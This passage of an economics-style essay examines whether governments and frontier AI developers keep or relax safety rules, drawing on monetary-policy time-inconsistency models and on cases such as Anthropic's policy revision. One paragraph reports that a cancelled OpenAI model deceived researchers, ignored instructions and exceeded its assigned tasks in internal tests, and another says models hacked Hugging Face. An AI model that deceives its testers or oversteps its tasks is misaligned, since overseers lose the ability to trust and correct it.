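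Officials had other new reasons to soften the rules. Kraus mentions growing evidence that AI was profitable and useful at work, and stronger competition with China. Both would have changed which rule was best, even for a government that never thought about sunk costs.

The table gives the most likely diagnosis for each American case. It omits firms' expectations because there is little evidence about them for most of these rules.

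| Case | Was it law when the change came? | Had those responsible supported it? | Was sunk spending a stated reason? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order, revoked in 2025 | Yes, as an executive order | No | No | New government with other aims |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No | No | No | Disagreement, perhaps with lobbying; not time inconsistency |
| SB 53, kept | Yes | Yes | Not relaxed | Cheap duties, so a weak test |
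| RAISE Act, weakened around signature | Signed but not in force | Hochul apparently not; legislators yes | No | Bargain before the rule could bind; slightly uncertain |
| Polis's support for a moratorium | Yes | Yes, with reservations | No | Disagreement or lobbying; uncertain |
| 2025 attempts to override state laws | State laws, yes | No | No | Disagreement between governments |
| 2026 federal bills | State laws, yes; federal bills not passed | Mixed | No | Uncertain, as they could loosen or tighten the rules |
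| Stricter proposals in California and New York | Not yet | Both governors had resisted similar rules | No | New information and electoral politics; the balance is uncertain |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Yes, under existing consumer law | Not applicable | No | Enforcement after new incidents; uncertain until it ends |

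## Whether AI developers expect relaxation and act on it

A safety rule poses a time-inconsistency problem only if developers expect the government to relax it and prepare less as a result. As of December 2026, there is almost no direct evidence that any frontier developer has done this. Nobody seems to have measured it, and developers' own accounts of their safety policies point more to competition with each other than to expected relaxation.

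### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that developers expect relaxation and act on it would be a fall in safety spending when relaxation became more likely. One could compare spending before and after events such as European companies' request for a pause in regulation in July 2025 or Trump's order against state AI laws that December. A developer counting on relaxation would first cut slow work that only the rule made worthwhile, such as protecting model weights from hostile states, and keep the work that customers pay for.

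No frontier developer seems to publish the figures needed to test whether developers expect regulation to be relaxed and act on that expectation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that a new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. But it gives no total for safety spending and no earlier figure for comparison.

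Public companies must warn investors about risks to their business. A developer that had spent heavily to prepare for a rule might list its repeal as a risk, while an unprepared one might list its enforcement. But lawyers write these warnings to cover every danger they can think of, and a company counting on leniency would have no reason to say so. No published study seems to have used these warnings to infer what frontier developers expect.

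Lobbying for a delay does not show whether a developer expects the rules to be relaxed unless we also know what the developer is doing in the meantime. A firm that asks for an extra year while it builds the required safeguards may need the time. Nobody seems to have compared developers' lobbying with their preparations to comply.

Comparing firms that face the same rule could also help show whether one of them could have done more, though the EPA's comparison of carmakers didn't settle this for Chrysler. Such firms also face much the same chance that the rule will be relaxed, so a difference in preparation usually has another cause. The exception is a firm that thinks it is too important for the government to punish.

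The European delay produced only a commissioner's remark and a few surveys, none of them about frontier developers.

### Other reasons to spend little or a lot

Competition can make developers rush even if they don't expect the government to relax its rules. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two firms whose AI systems become better and safer with more development time, but the first to release wins more of the market. Suppose each year of work closes about 63 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect system, firms discount profits at 10 percent a year, and the first to release takes 60 percent of the market. In Qi's equations, a firm with no rival would then release after about 2.4 years, while a firm with a rival is willing to release after about 0.7 years.

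Doubt about the danger has a similar effect. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once capabilities get ahead of safety research. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both slow to the pace of safety research. Racing forever is then more profitable for both if the chance of disaster is below 5 percent a year. A firm that puts the chance at 1 percent will want to race however strict it expects the government to be. At intermediate levels of risk, firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

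A developer may also spend little because the rules don't require more. It can comply fully with a duty to publish a safety framework and still do almost none of the research that a stricter rule would require.

High spending is no easier to interpret, because liability, reputation and sincere concern could together keep a developer spending on safety even if it expected every AI law to fail. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do. If most developers adopt a safety practice, one that skips it may have to pay damages when something goes wrong.

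### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The most detailed evidence about a developer's expectations comes from Anthropic. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

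Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for the most capable models would be very hard for a single company to achieve. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed those safeguards, but found they had moved slowly and put competitiveness first.

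Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change affected future safeguards rather than existing ones. For example, Anthropic had committed to protecting model weights against state-level attackers, but it now recommends this protection for the whole industry instead. In return, the company promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

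So Anthropic came to expect less from governments and promised less itself. That supports one part of Kydland and Prescott's argument, that expected policy affects what firms do early on. But no government had announced a rule requiring these safeguards, so Anthropic wasn't predicting that a government would abandon one. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic now spends less on security than it would have under the old policy, and its new goals include ambitious security research.

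Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused and its rivals didn't, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Qi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

### Can a company be time-inconsistent with itself?

A company's promise to itself can be time-inconsistent in the same way as a government's rule. Anthropic wanted to motivate its staff to build safeguards faster by adopting a policy that made launches depend on them. Staff who expected managers to launch without the safeguards would have less reason to hurry. If the model was then ready before the safeguards, managers would have to hold back an expensive product or break the promise.

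Anthropic also hoped its promise would persuade other companies and governments to adopt similar rules. Once they had decided, pausing would hurt Anthropic as much as before but could no longer affect their decision.

The 2026 revision fits this structure only partly. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were harder to apply than it expected, and changed the policy before any model forced it to choose whether to comply. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, it replaced a plan it might not have carried out with a "consistent" one, in which it promises only what it will later want to do. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, think this is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep.

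They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or a pause. Ruckelshaus faced similar pressure when he judged whether Chrysler had acted in good faith.

An earlier change looks more like a developer relaxing a rule just as it takes effect. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the dangers in question did not warrant that protection. That may be right, in which case Anthropic corrected a standard that was too broad. But we can't tell from the timing alone whether it would have made the same correction if the original standard had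 been easy to meet.

A government has less reason than a company to break this kind of promise. When one company pauses, its rivals can take its customers, but a government can hold back every developer that sells in its market. A company also keeps the revenue from a release and bears little of the harm. In the earlier numerical example, the government would block a finished model with an expected harm of 20, but the developer would still earn 12 from releasing it. Developers can therefore be tempted to break their own rules when a government would not be, so a company's broken promise is weak evidence that a government would break one too.

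Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy may damage trust in other promises. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

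### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy had always allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

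OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. The clause allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

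Both clauses are contingent rules, so a developer that uses one as written is following its plan. But the clauses can spread a relaxation from one company to another. If a government weakened a rule and one developer responded by releasing a high-risk model with few safeguards, its rivals' clauses would let them loosen their own safeguards too. Developers that expected this would have another reason to doubt that expensive preparation would be worthwhile.

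Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to a lower starting level of safeguards and promised to raise it in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it has promised to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can make such a case and Anthropic can't yet match them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

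The default matters most when developers can't see what their rivals are doing. Without evidence about rivals, OpenAI's clause keeps the stricter safeguards in place, while Anthropic's policy keeps the weaker ones. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether its promises apply. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can hold only if rivals can observe them and detect violations. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

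### OpenAI holds back a finished model

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 without a government ordering it to. In August, it announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of the same kind on hold. Its models had hacked Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI said tightening security had meant "great cost and delays" for its research.

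The following month, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that it had already trained and that had been due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

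OpenAI therefore kept its own rule after spending money on the model, which counts against a simple prediction that developers will always release what they have paid for. But OpenAI may have given up little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers had close substitutes. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a worse product.

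Fear of stricter rules could explain some of this caution. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced the August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that didn't slow down. If OpenAI was trying to avoid tougher laws, it was acting on an expectation that government would tighten rules rather than relax them.

OpenAI's lobbying also suggests that it is not trying to make safety rules fail, since it has asked for more of them. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules, preferably before Congress adjourned. It also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to a jump in AI capabilities.

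OpenAI gave up little by endorsing these bills, however. One mainly regulates companies that make synthetic genes, another regulates AI auditors, a third creates a process for approving independent assessors, and the fourth protects children who use companion chatbots. OpenAI went further later that month in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's support for a specific bill with that requirement would be better evidence.

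Both companies have also prepared for the laws already in force. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and Anthropic has a similar one. They evidently weren't relying on these laws to disappear, although writing such documents takes few resources compared with securing a data centre.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

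*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* helps explain why a developer might ask for a strict rule and why a weak one could do harm. It models two firms in a supply chain. A general developer builds an AI model and brings its safety to a level β₀. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. Their profits are:

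General developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the general developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each firm's safety work. The government announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms before either invests.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The formulas then give these results:

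| Minimum safety level | General developer's level | Final level | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level it receives, so all the general developer's work ends up in the final product. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the general developer can leave all the work to the specialist. The final product is then less safe than it would have been without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. The paper proves that, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak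 minimum has this effect.

Strict minimums for both firms double the level of safety and make both better off. An informal agreement couldn't achieve this. If the general developer raised the model's safety to 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, which would raise the specialist's profit to 0.313 and leave the general developer with 0.125. The general developer would foresee this and do less. A law makes the specialist's promise to go further believable, and the firms together would pay up to 0.125 for one.

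The result applies less directly to OpenAI and Anthropic because they compete instead of working on the same product, so neither relies on the other to finish its safety work. A common rule could still reassure each that the other won't skimp on safety.

### If developers expect the rule to weaken

In the model, firms never doubt that the government will enforce its announced minimum. Adding that doubt to the model shows how much the benefits of a strict rule depend on firms believing it will be enforced.

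Suppose the government announces the strict minimums, and the general developer brings its model to 0.5. If the government then drops the specialist's minimum, the general developer earns 0.125 instead of 0.25. The rule leaves it better off than no rule only if it thinks the chance of this relaxation is below 50 percent. Relaxation hurts the firm that prepared first and benefits the one that moves later, as the D.C. Circuit feared would happen with carmakers.

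Safety can end up lower when developers expect the government to weaken a rule than when they expect it to repeal the rule. The general developer does no safety work if it thinks the government will end up requiring a safety level of only 0.4, and only from the specialist. If it expects full repeal, it does its usual 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5.

The general developer's expectation that the government will relax the rule can also cause it to be relaxed. Once the general developer has done nothing, the specialist would lose money at any minimum above 0.5. If the government insisted on 1, the specialist would give up and there would be no product, so a government that wanted the product would have to set the minimum at 0.5 or less. This resembles strategic under-investment, but the general developer holds back only because it expects the government to relax the rule. It would gain nothing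 by holding back to force the change, since the most it could earn that way is 0.25, the same as under the strict rule.

The effect of relaxation therefore depends on which duties the government relaxes as well as how many. The EU's delay was the reverse of the arrangement that backfires in the model, because it mainly spared companies that build AI into products and services rather than developers of general-purpose models. The danger would be greater if a government dropped its requirements for frontier developers but kept a weak requirement for their customers. If developers expected that, they might start leaving more of the safety work to their customers before the law changed, though nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

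## When a government can keep a rule it is tempted to drop

A government that would gain today from relaxing a rule may still keep it, because developers will remember if it gives in. They will then expect it to give in again and will prepare less for later rules. When the future harm from this outweighs the immediate gain, the government has a reason to keep the rule even if nothing forces it to.

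In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) worked out when a central bank can keep an inflation rule it is tempted to break. In their model, the bank gains from surprise inflation, but the public then expects high inflation in the next period. They call the gain the "temptation" and the discounted future loss the "enforcement". The bank keeps its rule only if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

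### The reputation condition

Let G be the one-off gain from relaxing a rule, and L the loss in each later period because developers no longer believe the government. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight officials give to the next period relative to the present one. If trust never returns, the future losses are δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which add up to δL/(1 − δ). The rule holds if

G ≤ δL/(1 − δ)

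or, rearranged,

δ ≥ G/(G + L)

The finished AI model from the earlier example has benefits of 14 and an expected harm of 8, so the gain from releasing it, G, is 6. If developers would then stop believing the government and build another such model every second year, each leaving society worse off by 4, the loss L would average 2 a year. The government will keep the rule only if δ is at least 6/8, or 0.75. Officials will therefore block the model if they give next year 80 percent of the weight they give this year, but release it if they give next year 70 percent.

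The condition is harder to meet if developers come to trust the government again after it breaks the rule. In Barro and Gordon's main case, the public's distrust lasts one period, so the enforcement is only δL. In the example, δL is less than 2 however patient the officials are, so the rule fails. With δ at 0.9, distrust would have to last at least four years to protect the rule. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to determine how long distrust lasts, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting what a particular government will do.

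A government that can't keep the ideal rule can sometimes keep a weaker one. Suppose a central bank would produce 10 percent inflation if it had no reputation to protect, and δ is 0.8. In Barro and Gordon's model, the bank can't credibly promise zero inflation, but it can credibly promise about 1.1 percent. Allowing a little inflation greatly reduces the temptation to create more, and it hardly changes what the bank would lose by breaking its promise.

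Something similar applies to AI models, because the more dangerous a finished model is, the less a government gains by releasing it. If δ is 0.6 and L is still 2, the government's reputation is worth 3. It can then credibly threaten to block a model with an expected harm of 11, which it would gain 3 by releasing, but not the model with an expected harm of 8. If the expected harm is above 14, it can make the threat credibly without a reputation.

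### What shortens the government's horizon

Officials who care only about their own time in office become less patient when they face elections. Barro and Gordon treat a chance that the game will end as a lower δ. If officials would give next year a weight of 0.95 when certain to stay in office, a three-in-four chance of staying lowers that weight to about 0.71, which is too low for them to keep the rule in the example.

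Officials may also give the present extra weight simply because it is the present. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, adds this bias to Barro and Gordon's model and finds that it narrows the range of inflation targets a central bank can keep. If officials in the AI example discount all future losses by a further 30 percent, the lowest δ that sustains the rule rises from 0.75 to 0.81.

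Fast progress in AI can make a rule either harder or easier for a government to keep. A reputation for enforcing a rule is worth little if the rule will be obsolete in two years. But if later models are more dangerous, losing developers' trust does more harm. If L grew by 10 percent a year, the government would keep the rule at any δ above about 0.70.

Some people expect a single AI system to become so capable that ordinary regulation stops mattering. If everyone knew when that would happen, concern for its reputation would stop holding the government to its rule well before then. At its last decision, the government would have no reputation left to protect, so it would relax the rule. Developers would foresee this, so the government would have no reason to protect its reputation at the previous decision either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Barro and Gordon avoid this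 problem by assuming that nobody knows the end date. That assumption is reasonable for AI, but officials who think the end is near will still behave impatiently.

A possible catastrophe also shortens officials' horizon. If officials with a δ of 0.8 see a 10 percent chance each year of a disaster that would make their reputation irrelevant, their effective δ is 0.72. But if they believe the model awaiting release could itself cause the disaster, that risk also adds to the expected harm of releasing it, which makes release less attractive. This effect is likely to be much larger than the effect of the shorter horizon.

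### Few firms and frequent decisions

A government that relies on reputation has one advantage in frontier AI, which is that it deals with the same few developers repeatedly. They release models every few months, so a government that gives in may face the consequences quickly. Officials who weight next year at 0.7 weight the next half-year at about 0.84. They would keep the rule if the loss of 2 came every six months instead of every year.

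Each developer can also see how the government treats its rivals. Punishing a government that gives in requires no sacrifice from developers, because they just stop paying for safety work they no longer expect to need.

Reputation works better when outsiders can see whether the government kept its word. Stokey describes a central bank that can either fix its exchange rate or target the growth of the money supply. The public sees the exchange rate directly but has to infer money growth from inflation, which also depends on events outside the bank's control. People will therefore sometimes stop trusting a bank that kept its promise. A bank without other means of commitment may do better by fixing the exchange rate, even if this controls inflation less precisely.

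Anyone can see whether a government let a developer release an AI model after it failed a required test, but it is much harder to see whether officials accepted inadequate safeguards. New York will find it harder to earn a reputation for strictness, even if it enforces its law well, because it has decided to keep incident reports out of public records.

Experiments give some reason to doubt how well reputation works. In *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2018) ran a repeated version of Barro and Gordon's game in the laboratory and concluded that reputation was "a poor substitute for commitment". The game leaves out much of what restrains real officials, such as colleagues and a press that remembers, but it is also far simpler than regulating AI.

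### Officials who see the trap

The standing criticism of this literature is that officials understand the problem and can choose to avoid it. In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, the economist Bennett McCallum accepts that central bankers would like lower unemployment than the economy can sustain. But he argues that thoughtful ones realise that pursuing it through surprise inflation is counterproductive on average, so they behave as if they were bound by a rule.

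American experience fits this criticism. According to Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency*, the Federal Reserve announced a numerical inflation target only in 2012 but had acted as if it had one since at least 1990. Inflation averaged 5.2 percent from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0 percent after that. The Federal Reserve may have recognized the trap, as McCallum suggests, or it may have been protecting its reputation; the figures are consistent with either explanation.

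The usual reply is that seeing the trap doesn't remove the temptation. Once people expect low inflation, a surprise would still pay, and people who know the officials' aims know this too. Whittaker (2001), in *The Reputational Constraint on Monetary Policy*, finds McCallum's argument plausible but inconsistent with the standard assumption that people make the best possible forecast of policy. It works if people instead judge officials by their past conduct. In Whittaker's model, average inflation is then

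(1 − δ)/(1 − δλ)

times the level that officials would otherwise produce, where λ measures how slowly expectations adjust. If δ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, inflation falls to 18 percent of that level. Whittaker considers this more realistic, because people would need an enormous amount of data to learn to forecast policy perfectly.

Some central bankers have lost interest in the question. In *Monetary Policy Today* (2006), Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, considered the debate finished, "although others may disagree".

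McCallum's criticism applies only partly to AI. A minister can understand that giving in to one developer will encourage the rest. But developers have very little past government conduct to judge by, since the EU could not enforce its duties for general-purpose AI until August 2026 and New York's law takes effect in 2027. Central banks set interest rates many times a year and can usually correct a mistake, whereas a government might have to make its most important decision about AI before it has any track record.

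In another version of Barro and Gordon's model, the central bank accepts a painful policy in ordinary times so that it can keep the public's trust and act more freely in an emergency. An AI regulator could likewise try to build a reputation by enforcing its rule on an AI model with close substitutes, since blocking that model would do customers little harm.

### Delegation

Officials who want to keep a rule but expect to give in can hand the decision to a body with different priorities. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1985 proposal by the economist Kenneth Rogoff to put an independent central bank under someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. An AI safety body built on the same principle would give harm more weight than society does. To block the finished model with an expected harm of 8, it would have to weight harm at more than 1.75 times its true value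 (14/8). To block every model that wasn't worth building, it would have to weight harm at 3.5 times its true value.

Such a body will sometimes be too strict. Suppose a developer trains a model that is worth building at an expected harm of 3, but later tests raise the estimate to 6. Releasing the model would still benefit society by 8, but a body that multiplies harm by 3.5 would block it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* notes the same drawback in Rogoff's proposal, since the chosen banker could be too averse to inflation for society's good.

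Delegation also helps only if the government can't easily overrule the body it delegates to. McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the problem, because someone still has to enforce the contract. Jensen agrees in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (1997) that delegation doesn't solve the problem if a government can change its mind at no cost.

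Suppose, then, that overruling the AI safety body would do the government political damage worth 3. The net gain from releasing the model falls from 6 to 3, and the rule holds at any δ above 0.6. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* similarly finds that costs of replacing a central banker let less patient governments sustain zero inflation. But Jensen finds that such costs improve poor outcomes while making the best policy less credible.

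A rule is also harder to relax when several institutions must agree to the change. *The limits of delegation* argues that this requirement can add credibility, depending on political conditions, including who controls the agenda. In the EU, the Commission, Parliament and Council all had a say over the AI Act's dates, yet they agreed in just over seven months to postpone the high-risk duties.

A strict body is the wrong choice if the government is tempted to tighten rules after developers have invested, so the diagnosis has to include which way the government is tempted to change them. In the earlier example of a model with an expected harm of 3, society gained 1 only if the developer could trust the government not to demand a costly safeguard. A body that gave harm extra weight would demand the safeguard, and the developer wouldn't build the model.

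### Keeping enforcement cheap

A government can also limit in advance the harm that enforcing the rule would cause. Money and Banking's primer applies this idea to banks so large that their failure could bring down the financial system. It argues that a law against bailouts wouldn't work, because legislators would repeal it in a crisis, much as Congress created a rescue fund in October 2008. The primer recommends high capital requirements, stress tests and a procedure for recapitalising failing banks, so that refusing a bailout would no longer cause an economic disaster.

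Staged duties would do the same for AI. In the numerical version of Kleit's model, a firm should do 3 units of work before the deadline, and the government gains 27 by granting relief if the firm has done none. If the government instead requires 1 unit at each of three earlier dates and enforces each date, the firm can be at most 1 unit behind, and the government gains at most 3 by granting relief. With L again at 2, the lowest δ that sustains the rule falls from 0.93 to 0.6.

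For a secure data centre, the stages could be an approved design, construction and an inspection before the site opens. Research is harder to divide into stages because officials can't easily tell whether a team that missed one was lazy or unlucky. For research, it may be better to make the decision earlier, by requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they start an expensive training run. The government would then decide before the money is spent, as it would have with a law against building on the flood plain.

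Kydland and Prescott suggested a delay between deciding to change a policy and putting the change into effect. For instance, a law could apply any relaxation only to models whose training begins at least two years after the decision. Relaxing the rule would then have no effect on models that developers had already built. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that rules of this kind have to be simple and can't respond well to events nobody foresaw.

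### Contingent rules and the price of binding too tightly

A delay or a very strict regulator prevents the government from using what it has learned when the real reason for relaxing a rule is new evidence. A contingent rule lets the government respond to that evidence.

The table compares three approaches to the model that costs 10 to build and brings benefits of 14. The figures are society's net benefit.

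| Situation | Fixed ban | Contingent rule | Officials decide once the model exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm is 8 and no test can reduce the uncertainty | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Expected harm is 8, but a perfect test will show whether the model is dangerous | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Legislators put the harm at 8 and a minister puts it at 2; the minister is right | 0 | 0, unless they agree on a test | 2 |
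| The same disagreement, but the legislators are right | 0 | 0, unless they agree on a test | −4 |

A government that mistakes learning for time inconsistency bans a model it could have tested and loses 2.6. If it makes the opposite mistake, it leaves officials free to respond to evidence that never comes. They then release a model that nobody should have built, and the loss is 4. If these are the only two options, the government should choose the ban when it thinks the chance of having no useful test is above about 39 percent.

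A contingent rule does at least as well as either option in the first two situations, because it blocks the model unless the model passes the test. But someone has to decide in advance how good the test must be to justify building the model.

The condition should also depend on facts that developers can't manipulate. A rule that loosens if tests show less danger responds to evidence, but if it loosens whenever compliance turns out to be expensive, developers can get it loosened by not preparing to comply.

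### Disagreement about the rule

Binding future officials is hardest to defend when they never agreed with the rule. In the table, a ban saves 4 if the legislators are right about the harm and forgoes 2 if the minister is right, so it is the better choice if the legislators have more than a one-third chance of being right. But the legislators would put that chance near 100 percent and the minister near zero, so they can't settle their dispute with this calculation. Evidence and argument might change someone's mind, and until then an election decides who makes the choice.

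A legislature that treats this dispute as time inconsistency will set up a body that shares its own view and make it hard to overrule. If the legislators are wrong, their mistake will persist even after voters replace them. Their opponents can use the same methods once in power, for instance to make a permissive policy hard to reverse. Developers would then face rules set by whichever side had last managed to entrench its policy.

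Stokey makes a case for limiting successors when governments are sometimes farsighted and sometimes myopic. If myopic ones are likely enough, a simple rule that is hard to change can help, because it restrains them a great deal and does little harm to farsighted ones. This argument is difficult to apply to AI policy because each side can describe the other as short-sighted. Money and Banking also points out that no government can commit its successors to a particular policy, so an attempt to entrench a disputed rule may provoke a repeal without protecting anyone.

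Treating time inconsistency as disagreement does a different kind of harm. If both main parties want a strict rule for future models but each would waive it for a finished one, more debate will only confirm that they agree. Changing the party in power makes no difference, and society loses 4 each time a developer takes advantage. In this case, neither party's voters lose anything if both parties accept a commitment in advance.

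Lobbying calls for a different remedy. Suppose the industry's support is worth another 3 to officials who release the model with an expected harm of 8. Their gain rises from 6 to 9, and they keep the rule only if δ is at least 0.82. Reducing the industry's influence, for example by limiting political donations, would address the cause more directly than a stricter regulator would.

A contingent rule can sometimes help with disagreement too. The legislators and the minister might never agree on how dangerous the model is, but still agree on an experiment that would change both their minds. If the law states what follows from each possible result before the developer spends its money, the side that turns out to be wrong will already have agreed to the consequences.
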